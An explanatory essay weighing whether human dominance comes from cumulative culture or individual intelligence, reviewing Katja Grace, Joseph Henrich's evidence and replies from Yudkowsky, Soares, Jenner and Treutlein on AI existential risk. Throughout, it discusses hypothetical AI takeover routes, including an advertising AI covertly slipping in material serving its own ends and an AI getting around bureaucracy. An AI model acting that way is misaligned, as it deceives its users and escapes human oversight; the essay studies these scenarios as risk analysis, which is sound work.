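# Whether humans dominate through culture or individual intelligence, and what that implies for AI

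## Katja Grace's argument that human power does not come from individual intelligence

Humans dominate other animals. When people and animals want the same land, people usually get it, and human expansion has wiped out whole species. Many writers on artificial intelligence attribute this dominance to humans' greater intelligence, and warn that machines more intelligent than humans would therefore come to dominate humans. Introductions to existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future from humans, often begin with this warning.

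The warning depends on a claim about where human power comes from. It might come from individual intelligence, meaning the problem-solving ability of a single mind, apart from the knowledge, tools and helpers that society gives it. Or it might come mostly from cumulative culture, meaning knowledge, tools and customs that people improve over generations until no one person could have invented them. If culture is the main source, a machine that solves problems better than any one person has not yet matched what made humans powerful.

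### The standard argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form. According to the Oxford Martin School's page for his book *Superintelligence* (2014), other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans owe their position to cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence.

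The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this comparison the gorilla problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it the second species argument and uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, though he grants that the logic is far from airtight. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lays out the argument step by step. In this version, humans dominate other species primarily because of superior cognitive abilities, so if another "species" with better cognitive abilities appears, humans will lose control of the future, and AI will be that species.

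Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has made an argument similar to the second species argument. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported his view that an AI much smarter than people would often simply take control from them, because that is the way to get things done. Unlike the second species argument, his reasoning does not rely on the history of humans and gorillas, because it concerns how a capable system pursues a goal.

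### Its place in the case for AI risk

Katja Grace of AI Impacts challenges that history in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She first lays out the case for existential risk as three claims: superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and the systems would be capable enough to take control of the future from humanity. "Superhuman" here means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

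The argument about human success belongs to the third part, where Grace distinguishes a fast route to disaster from a slow one. On the fast route, AI quickly destroys humanity, either because it becomes enormously intelligent or because minds only slightly better than human ones can come up with highly destructive ideas. On the slow route, AI systems gradually gain power and resources because their greater intelligence wins them more than the average person gets. On both routes, a machine is supposed to out-compete humans in general once its mental capacity exceeds that of one human.

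### Alice and Bob

Grace thinks individual intelligence is the wrong measure of human power, and she illustrates this with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas, along with furniture, electronics and information. Very little of the intelligence that produced Bob's comforts was his own. It came from Alice and everyone who lived between them, who accumulated small discoveries by sharing them.

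Besides inheriting more knowledge than Alice, Bob lives among far more people who coordinate with one another, and they have better tools for doing it. The most coordination Alice sees might be an occasional meeting of several tribes, with some trade, while Bob has banks, instant messaging and the internet.

The summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* from its publisher, OUP Canada, already accounts for technology and complex social organisation by crediting human brains with developing both. Grace accepts that all of this may ultimately come from intelligence and communication, but argues that no individual's intelligence is the source of human power. The two positions are therefore close, but they differ over an inference. Even if brains produced every tool humans own, a very large number of brains did it over a very long time, so it does not follow that one better brain could do the same.

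In Grace's view, human-level intelligence alone achieves almost nothing, only "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". An AI exactly as smart as a person but cut off from society should therefore fare about as well as Alice.

Even with full access to society's knowledge, an AI twice as smart as any human would not get technology that is twice as good. Nearly everything a person enjoys in a modern society comes from a shared stock of goods and technology. Each person's labour buys a small piece of that stock, and greater ability buys a larger piece. An engineer on double the usual salary may own a bigger house and a newer phone, but buys the phone from the same shop as everyone else. To own better technology than anyone else has, the engineer would have to invent it, and one person's addition to the stock is close to nothing, even when doubled.

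Grace suspects that people who imagine a slightly superhuman AI racing ahead with superior inventions have confused what a human does with what a human society does. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though the famously clever mathematician John von Neumann joined it. As a rough estimate, if the work had divided evenly, a recruit worth ten ordinary workers would have shortened a three-year project by less than three hours.

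Grace allows that certain individuals may have kept the project from needing twice as many person-years, though more likely by running things than by doing the science. One person in the right post may therefore have saved as much labour as the whole project used, so the head count of a hundred thousand does not by itself settle how much one person can matter. This leaves a narrower claim, that a somewhat superhuman AI could greatly reduce the effort a particular research project needs but could not by itself make humans obsolete across many projects at once.

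### Total labour and the best single mind

Grace notes an exception in a footnote. Suppose that mathematical problems come in levels of difficulty, and that several people can solve level 9 problems but nobody can solve a level 10 problem. Then human society cannot solve a level 10 problem either, no matter how many people can solve level 9 problems. The first AI to reach level 10 is only a little better than the best human, but on that measure it has passed the whole of humanity.

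The example separates two ways of measuring a society's ability. Work limited by total labour, such as building a factory or testing thousands of materials, depends on roughly the sum of everyone's ability. Other problems are limited by the best single mind, so the relevant measure is the maximum. In a society of 100,000 people whose average ability is 5 and whose best member scores 9, adding an AI at level 10 raises the sum from 500,000 to 500,010, or one part in 50,000, if we pretend that such scores can be added. It also raises the maximum from 9 to 10, which makes every level 10 problem solvable.

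Bostrom's book has a similar division. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading guide to one of its chapters, distinguishes collective superintelligence from quality superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best at tasks that split into parallel parts, while a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The guide's example of a task that splits badly is finding one fact on the internet quickly, since ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one.

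Grace says that how far the exception applies in a field depends on how much the field's achievements rely on its few most capable people and on how many people work in it. If a field has only five specialists, a newcomer slightly better than the best of them changes the field a good deal, even when the work is ordinary labour. Time matters too, because culture can lower a problem's level. A better notation or a new instrument may bring a level 10 problem down to level 9, which society can then solve without a cleverer mind.

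The footnote is important because one branch of the fast route to disaster depends on minds only slightly beyond the human range being able to find highly destructive ideas. Finding such an idea would be a level 10 problem. The comparison with the Manhattan Project does not rule out this possibility. Whether any such ideas exist depends on facts about weapons and strategy that cannot be inferred from the history of human success.

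### Evidence from animals, incomes and chess

Even if all this is true of Alice and Bob, the smartest might still end up in charge among rivals who draw on the same stock of knowledge. Hinton has come close to treating that as a rule. Fortune (2025) reported his remark that there is only one model of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, a mother and her baby.

Grace doubts that intelligence so reliably beats other advantages. Her first example is that elephants are far cleverer than gnats but do not rule them and have no obvious advantage over them in controlling the environment. This counts against the idea that greater intelligence automatically brings control over others, though it does not contradict Hinton, since gnats do not control elephants either. The example is fairly weak evidence, because elephants and gnats want such different things that they seldom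 compete.

Grace also compares people with one another. Geniuses today live much as their average contemporaries do, Mensa is not a major force in the world, and elected representatives are only somewhat brighter than their voters. Grace puts the income premium for someone with an IQ of 130 over someone of average IQ at very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year. The same figures appear in Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), which reports research by Jay Zagorsky. Zagorsky used 2004 interviews with 7,403 Americans who had taken a military aptitude test, and found that each IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 of extra yearly income. He found no strong relationship between intelligence and total wealth.

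That premium is tiny compared with the gap between Alice and Bob. An obvious objection is that thirty IQ points is a difference between two humans, and humans are too similar for such comparisons to be informative. Intelligence might matter more than any other trait and still explain little of the difference between creatures who all have nearly the same amount of it.

Grace replies with chess ratings. Under the Elo system, a player who is d points ahead should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, which is about 0.91 for a lead of 400 points. By Grace's figures, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, so the weaker player should score around one point in 100,000 games. The gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range looks wide compared with the range below it. The history of chess computers is consistent with this. AI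 Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from beginner level to superhuman play, ending in 2006, when the program Rybka overtook the highest human rating. If all human players were close in ability, machines should have passed through the range much faster.

The reply only partly works. As Grace says, the estimate for random play comes from guesses on a chess forum. At the estimate's lower end, the gap between random play and amateurs is much smaller than the human range, while at its upper end the gap is larger. Chess ratings also measure a trained skill, so they are weak evidence of how widely general intelligence varies. And a player with a 2,000-point lead wins practically every game, so a large advantage in competence is overwhelming where competence directly affects the result. Chess therefore supports Grace's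 case only if gaining power is unlike chess, and money, allies, social standing and a reputation for trustworthiness matter as much as skill. Grace believes they do, and knows of no theoretical reason why intelligence should eventually win out over such advantages.

### Wages, rights and ownership

Grace sums up the argument about human success in seven points, which carry it from history into economics:

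1. Connection with a large community of other minds, past and present, probably explains much more of human success than individual intelligence does.
2. The same is therefore likely to hold for AI. This leaves AI at least as likely to outperform humans, because a superhuman system is probably superhumanly good at taking in information and coordinating.
3. AI systems may still lack some of what society knows. People pick up habits and customs by living among others, and a factory embodies design work that its owner may be unable to put into words. Such tacit knowledge may not be on the internet.
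4. Society may not grant AI systems the affordances it grants people, meaning the things it lets someone do, such as trade under legal protection or take part in politics.
5. An entity will probably not produce achievements on the scale of a society unless it is itself on that scale.
6. An entity with smaller achievements will probably gain influence by taking part in the economy. It has no more reason to build a private stock of knowledge than a household has.
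7. If the proceeds go to the owners of AI systems, the systems have less chance to gather power step by step, and are at a severe disadvantage to humans.

The last of these matters most for the slow route to disaster. People turn ability into power largely by earning wages, and Grace expects that AI systems will generally receive none, since they presumably don't need pay to do the work they were trained for. People would own and run the systems and keep the money. AI systems might still gain some influence, for example if one that writes advertisements slipped in material that slightly serves its own ends. But these are forecasts about what people will permit, and people could decide otherwise.

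### How much the argument establishes

Grace concludes only that there are reasons to expect AI systems of around human-level ability "to not destroy the world immediately", and to gain power less easily than one might imagine. Grace describes a future in which each system adds more to technology than the best human genius but less than society as a whole, and its owners sell the results. As the systems become more capable, they might eventually take power anyway.

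Grace's argument gives reason to doubt that a few superhuman minds would quickly take over, but Grace grants that many AI systems with the combined capability of a million present-day civilisations probably could. Overall, Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

Grace also makes the concession that most weakens her objection, since her best guess is that AI systems easily do better than people at drawing on humanity's store of information and at coordinating. If so, AI may be in an even stronger position than the standard argument implies, and that argument's mistake about individual intelligence may make little difference to the outcome. AI Impacts' later *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* partly incorporates this point into the second species argument by attributing human dominance to superior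 "cognitive and coordination abilities", but it still lists culture as a counterargument.

Grace supports the historical claim with the example of Alice and Bob and very little anthropology. In a footnote, Grace names what seems to be the standard reference, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, but says she had not read it, did not know how controversial the idea was, and could not see how it could be false.

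## What the evidence says about why humans succeeded

Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate because of what they learn from one another. Grace's Alice and Bob live thousands of years apart, so almost anything might explain the difference between them. Henrich instead compares people of the same period and similar ability, some with local knowledge and some without it.

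### Lost explorers and poisonous roots

*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) begins with a failed expedition. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 men into the forests of Panama to look for a canal route, ignoring the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. The men were experienced frontiersmen with ample supplies. When their fishhook broke, they could not catch fish, and they failed to make the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. They repeatedly poisoned themselves on plants and animals, and survived mostly on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six men died before a British survey team with Cuna canoes and guides rescued the rest.

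Individual intelligence was not enough for Strain's men to live in the forest. They had human brains, language and a willingness to cooperate, and the same forest fed monkeys well. Intelligence may still have been necessary, since the Cuna, who had lived there for centuries, had the same kind of brain as well as the knowledge needed to live there.

Henrich attributes such knowledge to social learning, which means acquiring skills or knowledge from others. People prefer to copy those who are skilled, successful or prestigious, and they often follow the majority. If someone's fishing net turns out slightly better, through insight or a lucky mistake, others copy it. Culture accumulates this way, and after many generations the people making a net may not know why it works.

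Henrich uses cassava to show how badly individual reasoning can do. The root can cause cyanide poisoning, which South Americans prevent by grating, scraping, washing and boiling it, and then waiting. The poisoning appears only after years of eating, so a cook who dropped a step to save time would see no harm and might conclude that the step was useless. *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* (Collins, 2016) recounts that the Portuguese took the plant to West Africa without the procedure. Hundreds of years of poisoning followed. Some African groups have developed their own methods, but these spread slowly, so the problem persists.

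Traditional cooks in the Americas mix wood ash into maize meal. The ash releases niacin and so prevents pellagra, a deadly deficiency disease, but the cooks told interviewers that it was just their custom. By contrast, in *The Role of Causal Knowledge in the Evolution of Traditional Technology* (2021), Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood found that Hadza bowmakers in Tanzania understood some of the mechanics of their bows, but not all.

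Henrich also has a toy model in which a sociable population outdoes a clever one. A "Genius" invents a certain tool once in ten lifetimes and has one friend to learn from, while a "Butterfly" invents it once in a thousand lifetimes and has ten. Learning from a friend who has the tool works half the time. If x is the share of Geniuses who end up with the tool, then x = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5x, so x is about 18%. The same reasoning gives about 99.9% for the Butterflies.

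Collins points out that the result holds only for certain parameters. It also requires that Butterflies be able to make the invention at all. If none of them could, as with the level 10 problem in Grace's footnote, having more friends to learn from would not help.

### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

If humans are special mainly as learners, small children should beat apes at learning from others before they beat them at anything else. If humans have more general intelligence, children should do better at every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees with an average age of ten, and 32 orangutans with an average age of six.

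Each participant attempted 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in all. In the physical tasks, they had to track hidden rewards, compare quantities and choose tools that worked. In the social tasks, they had to copy a demonstrated solution, use or understand gestures, and work out what someone was looking at or trying to do, which psychologists call theory of mind.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
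|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The pattern fits Henrich's view well. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the scores showed no general intelligence factor, meaning that those who did well on one kind of task did not tend to do well on the others. They conclude that the human difference is not simply "more cerebral horsepower".

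These averages combine very different results on individual tasks. About two-thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from the social-learning scale, which had only three trials. In the physical tests, 74% of chimpanzees used a stick to reach a reward and only 23% of children did, while children were better at the three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the distinctively human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would give reasoning a larger role in explaining human success.

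Critics also questioned whether the test was fair to apes. In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal, Boesch, Horner and Whiten (2008) objected that the children were tested by a member of their own species, with a parent beside them and verbal instructions, while the apes were tested by another species, alone and without instructions. These differences would matter most in the social tasks, and apes do learn from other apes.

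Herrmann's team replied that the children had been shyer than the apes with unfamiliar people and objects, and that shyness did not predict social scores. The one study that compared human with ape demonstrators had found no difference. The team agreed that apes are skilled social learners, but said that apes often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, whereas children follow the demonstration closely. The 10% score may therefore reflect unwillingness to copy as much as inability. This still fits Henrich's view that people's readiness to trust what others do helps culture accumulate.

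Tomasello and Call (2008) responded to Boesch's broader concern that captive apes and Western children are unrepresentative. They found no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild apes, or that very young Western children differ from other children their age in basic abilities.

The equal physical scores are harder to interpret. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable with those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for ravens. If the battery barely separates monkeys from chimpanzees, equal scores for chimpanzees and children are weak evidence that they reason equally well.

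*Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, they did about equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children were ahead, while the apes had stayed at their two-year-old level. The children's early social skills may have let them learn more from other people, as Herrmann's team would expect, or general intelligence may mature later in humans. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because four-year-olds have both older brains and two more years of culture than two-year-olds.

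### Tasmania and the number of learners

Henrich uses the term "collective brain" for a population whose members learn from one another, and argues that its size and connections limit how much it can invent and retain. Henrich (2004) applies this argument to Tasmania in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago.

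When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had hundreds more. Bone tools had become rarer from about 8,000 years ago and then disappeared. Fish bones also vanished from the archaeological record, though some archaeologists think the bones came from seals' stomachs and that Tasmanians had never fished.

In Henrich's model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short. The typical loss is α, and β measures how widely the results scatter, so a few learners do better than the person they copied. Henrich uses a Gumbel distribution for the results, a curve with a long upper tail. With that distribution the best of N results lies, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above the typical one, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since the typical result is α below the old best, skill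 changes each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). This threshold is about 616 learners when α/β is 7, and about 1,674 for a harder skill with an α/β of 8.

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had roughly 800 effective learners at European contact. In his model, the easier skill then gains 0.26β per generation and the harder one loses 0.74β, whereas with 4,000 learners both would improve. A shrinking population can therefore keep improving its simple tools while losing its difficult ones. Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania, where stone tools gradually improved as bone tools died out.

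α and β depend partly on learners' minds, although the equation has no separate term for intelligence. Lowering α by an amount equal to β has the same effect as multiplying the number of learners by e, about 2.7. In the model, better minds and more learners can therefore partly replace each other.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute both the model linking population size to skill and the historical evidence for it. They argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents and seldom from the most skilled person available. In their simulations, the link between population size and skill disappears if learners copy only parents or only the majority.

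Vaesen and colleagues say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. The points were easy to make, by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface, and Tasmanians kept making harder things, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. The researchers also reviewed eight studies that weighed population size against at least one other possible cause of complex culture, and only two found an effect of population size.

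Later in 2016, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, the whole right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p, which slows the change but leaves the threshold unchanged. They also cited evidence that foragers first learn from their parents and then update from more successful people.

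This answers the claim that the model only works if everyone copies the most skilled person. But the adjusted equation assumes that no skill is lost on average when children copy a parent, since skill stays constant when p is zero. If children also tended to fall short of their parents, a population would need more learners to maintain its skills.

Henrich's group also objected that the negative studies used census counts, when the theory concerns the number of people who share information. A small band in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a large collective brain. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody has records of who learned from whom. The group left the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper.

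Findings from studies of living and recent societies differ roughly by how people get their food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that, in several surveys of hunter-gatherers, environmental risk, such as the danger that food will run out, predicted toolkits better than population density did.

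Laboratory results are mixed as well. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups accumulated more skill. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes flew further over the generations when each participant could learn from one earlier maker, but not from two or four. The extra designs may have overloaded people's memories. Two to four people to learn from is far fewer than Henrich's hundreds, but the result suggests that more examples help only learners who can sort through them.

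The effect of population size is unsettled. Henrich's more basic claim does not depend on that effect, because even a small society inherits far more than any member could invent alone.

### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning more of the credit. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), he argues that human ancestors survived by working out how things behave. Plants and animals take many generations to evolve new defences, but people can use reasoning to devise a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime. Language makes such knowledge more valuable because people can trade it without losing it, which rewards cooperation. On this account, reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together, each making the others more useful.

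In their answer, *The Cultural Niche* (2011), Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich accept that people may be smarter than other animals, but deny that anyone is smart enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat. They disagree with Pinker mainly about how improvements arise. Pinker expects someone to see why a change would help, while they think that people make many changes with almost no idea whether they will help, and keep the ones that work.

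In *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology*, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can improve a technology over generations without understanding it better. Participants moved four weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in a chain of five saw the last two designs and their speeds. The wheels got faster along the chains, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would roll faster. When participants could also pass on their theories, these were often wrong or incomplete, and their successors tried a narrower range of designs as a result.

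In *Technical Reasoning Is Important for Cumulative Technological Culture* (2021), François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment and found that understanding did grow as the wheels improved. The task also makes improvement without understanding unusually easy, since a wheel with four movable weights has few possible designs and every trial gives an exact speed. Most changes to a canoe or an engine would make it worse, so a builder who can rule out bad ideas in advance has a large advantage.

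Henrich's own example of the steam engine shows both processes. Early engines came before thermodynamics and helped people discover it, and engineers then used the theory to build better engines.

### Culture in other animals

Social learning alone can't explain human dominance if other species have it too. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, are sympathetic to Henrich but complain that he never says exactly what sets human cultural learning apart. Young rats seek out a feeding adult and eat what it eats. Other animals also copy successful or older individuals and follow the majority.

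Two experiments published in 2024 weakened the idea that only human culture is cumulative, which had been the usual answer for years. In one, reported in *Bumblebees Socially Learn Behaviour Too Complex to Innovate Alone*, Alice Bridges and colleagues built a puzzle box that took two steps to open and gave a reward only after the second. No bee solved it unaided. The researchers trained a few bees by temporarily rewarding the first step as well, and some untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from them without that extra reward.

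In *Chimpanzees Use Social Information to Acquire a Skill They Fail to Innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees a device for three months, and none worked out how to use it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others picked up the skill. In both this experiment and the one with bees, humans came up with the skill. Bees and chimpanzees can evidently learn from others something they would not discover alone, but that is not the same as building up such skills themselves.

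Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman (2024) draw a different distinction between human and animal culture in *Human Culture Is Uniquely Open-Ended Rather Than Uniquely Cumulative*. They argue that some animal traditions accumulate but then stop, while human culture has no evident limit because people can think of and communicate an endless range of new combinations. If they are right, individual minds are part of the explanation for human success, because the ideas a mind can hold and pass on determine how far its culture can develop.

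### Brains and culture evolving together

Henrich argues that culture and brain size drove each other's growth. In his account, once useful knowledge began to build up, perhaps two million years ago, people who were better at acquiring and storing it had more surviving children. Natural selection therefore enlarged the brain, and larger brains supported more culture, which favoured still larger brains.

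When humans evolved the crucial social skills is open to dispute. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that *Homo erectus* had them one to two million years ago, because its brain grew much as a chimpanzee's does and there are few signs that its groups differed culturally.

Some evidence suggests that selection for social learning also improves individual problem-solving. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two closely related species in zoos, where conditions were alike. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean ones. This would be expected if the same mental abilities serve both social and individual learning, but two species are a very small sample and may differ for other reasons.

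Collins questions whether culture alone drove brain growth. People in small-scale societies may know 3,000 to 5,000 words, while a typical American 17-year-old knows 40,000 to 60,000. If brains evolved to hold the culture of their time, it is unclear why they could hold so much more, and other pressures may have helped enlarge them. Clarke and Heyes suggest that culture may also improve minds without genetic change, because children could acquire some of their learning skills, as well as their knowledge, from the people around them.

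Human success therefore required both a culture and a brain able to use it. Strain's men had the brain but lacked the local culture, and they starved. Herrmann's apes grew up in close contact with people but still learned little from a demonstration. Because brains and culture evolved together, the choice between "culture" and "intelligence" is partly a false choice. The evidence supports Grace's claim that a single clever mind achieves little without a society's knowledge, but a difference between human and chimpanzee minds also allowed humans, and not chimpanzees, to accumulate so much of that knowledge.

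## The reply that greater intelligence would prevail anyway

Even if Grace and Henrich are right that a clever mind achieves little without a society's knowledge, machines might still come to dominate. They might use human knowledge much better than people do, or keep improving until all of human society is no match for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued against a cultural account of intelligence in 2017, five years before Grace wrote.

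### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky was answering François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning software Keras. In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet had argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one again, soon leaving human intelligence far behind. Chollet thinks human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in civilisation's books, computers, mathematics and science. He argues that if a better brain were enough, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional control over their surroundings, and they don't. He accepts that civilisation may one day build a superhuman AI, but thinks that AI, like a person, could not build its own successor alone.

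In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technological artefacts.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky says he can't see what difference the word "individual" makes. He argues that if a mass of computing hardware pursues a goal coherently, the practical consequences are the same whether we call it one agent or a hundred. That settles the question of labels, but Grace's objection is about quantity. She argues that one mind adds almost nothing to the labour of a whole society, and that a hundred minds don't add much either.

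His comparison with chimpanzees is stronger. Human and chimpanzee intelligence both depend on the body, surroundings and companions, yet humans have walked on the Moon and even the most intelligent chimpanzees have never built a rocket. Less intelligent species can't understand the artefacts that surround people, so how much a creature can gain from a culture depends on its mind. A better mind than ours might get far more out of the same libraries.

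Yudkowsky also has a genetic explanation for why geniuses live much like everyone else. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the separate genes. Complex mental machinery therefore tends to be common to the whole species, and John von Neumann's brain was a variation on the usual design. An AI could have a different design. This is a good reason not to treat the human range as a limit on all minds. It is a weaker objection to Grace's argument, which concerns a superhuman AI only slightly beyond that range.

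Chollet also pointed out that children who grow up without human culture never develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the visual cortex doesn't develop well without light either, and nobody concludes that the ability to see is stored in the light. Evolution relies on whatever is always present. Human children have always had other people around them, so we can't infer from their need for company how much of their intelligence comes from it, or whether an engineer could supply the same thing another way.

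### What AlphaGo Zero showed

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from the board game Go. Human skill at Go is a good example of cumulative culture, since players learn from masters and from a huge stock of recorded games. Yudkowsky thinks even the most talented person, reinventing the game alone, would lose to a professional of the lowest rank. DeepMind's program AlphaGo started by learning from recorded human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a more general system couldn't pass human skill at reasoning or science in the same way. He notes that humanity also developed its knowledge without an outside teacher, since people "didn't learn from aliens".

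Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. The rules are complete, a program can play both sides, and every game ends with an undisputed result, so a machine can make and correct mistakes as fast as its chips allow. Cassava poisoning suits it poorly, because the symptoms take years to appear and greater intelligence would not make them appear sooner. But a chemist can measure the cyanide directly instead of waiting for symptoms.

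Intelligence therefore speeds up discovery most where a quick test exists or someone can devise one. Mathematics and programming are fairly close to Go in this respect, since a computer can immediately check a formal proof or run code. But no simulator reliably predicts how a government will respond to a threat or whom a population will trust.

Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience, but says it doesn't follow that the amount is large. He also accepts that bottlenecks could slow progress. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but couldn't run new physical experiments, he guesses they might progress only fifty times faster. At that rate, they would still do ten years' work in about ten weeks.

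AlphaGo Zero and, before it, the chess computer Deep Blue are counterexamples to the sweeping premise that no single system can get much further on a problem than civilisation has. Yudkowsky asks why designing AI should be an exception, and Chollet's essay doesn't give a convincing reason. But one can also ask Yudkowsky why gaining power should be like Go, since it has no fixed rules and other people respond to what the machine does.

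Yudkowsky uses another example from games to argue that human minds combine badly. Garry Kasparov once won a game of chess against thousands of people, who were led by four chess masters and coordinated in an online forum. Choosing a chess move depends much more on the best available judgement than on total labour, so the result fits Grace's footnote about level 10 problems. It is weak evidence about work that thousands of people can share out. Kasparov had also learned from the same chess culture as his opponents.

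### Soares and the ribosome

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, responded to the part of Grace's essay about human success after Ronny Fernandez asked for his view on Twitter. According to a comment on the forum LessWrong, Soares replied that "ribosomes show that cognition-bound superpowers exist".

A ribosome is a molecular machine in living cells that links amino acids in the order given by a genetic message. The resulting chain folds into a protein, and proteins carry out most of the processes that build and run an organism. Ribosomes are general-purpose, in that they will make whatever protein their instructions describe. People can write genetic instructions too, but often don't know which ones would produce the molecular machine they want. A power is "cognition-bound" if someone lacks it only because they don't have the right idea.

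Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet contains a fuller version of the argument than Soares gave. Suppose an AI could work backwards from the protein it wanted to the sequence that would produce it. It could then design its own biology, and eventually machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky asks why such an AI would still depend on most of what the human economy produces. If it didn't, the shared stock of goods that makes Bob richer than Alice would no longer limit it.

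Ribosomes prove that molecular factories are possible and can build astonishing things, but not that a mind could design those things by thought alone. Natural selection found its designs through an immense number of trials, and a protein that folds as intended may still behave unexpectedly inside a living body. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, is evidence that computation can replace much laboratory work. But it learned from structures that biologists had spent decades determining, so it depended much more on human culture than AlphaGo Zero did.

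Thinking isn't always the slowest part of biological research, either. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky says that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to get around the bureaucracy. The ribosome example is therefore much more persuasive for a system far beyond human ability than for one slightly better than the best biologist.

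### Jenner and Treutlein on ever more capable systems

In their October 2022 reply to Grace, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein say that the danger of Grace's "somewhat more capable" system depends on how much more capable it is. Their argument doesn't rely on a slightly superhuman AI, however, because they say that people will by default go on building more capable systems, and that at some point those systems will be able to overpower humanity.

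Jenner and Treutlein expect this because some things people want, such as an end to all disease, are very hard to achieve. Competition makes other aims harder over time. An AI that places advertisements might be good enough to win an election without being dangerous, but if the other party has one too, winning will take a stronger AI. Eventually, they argue, people will want results that are harder to achieve than taking power from humanity, and will build systems that can deliver them.

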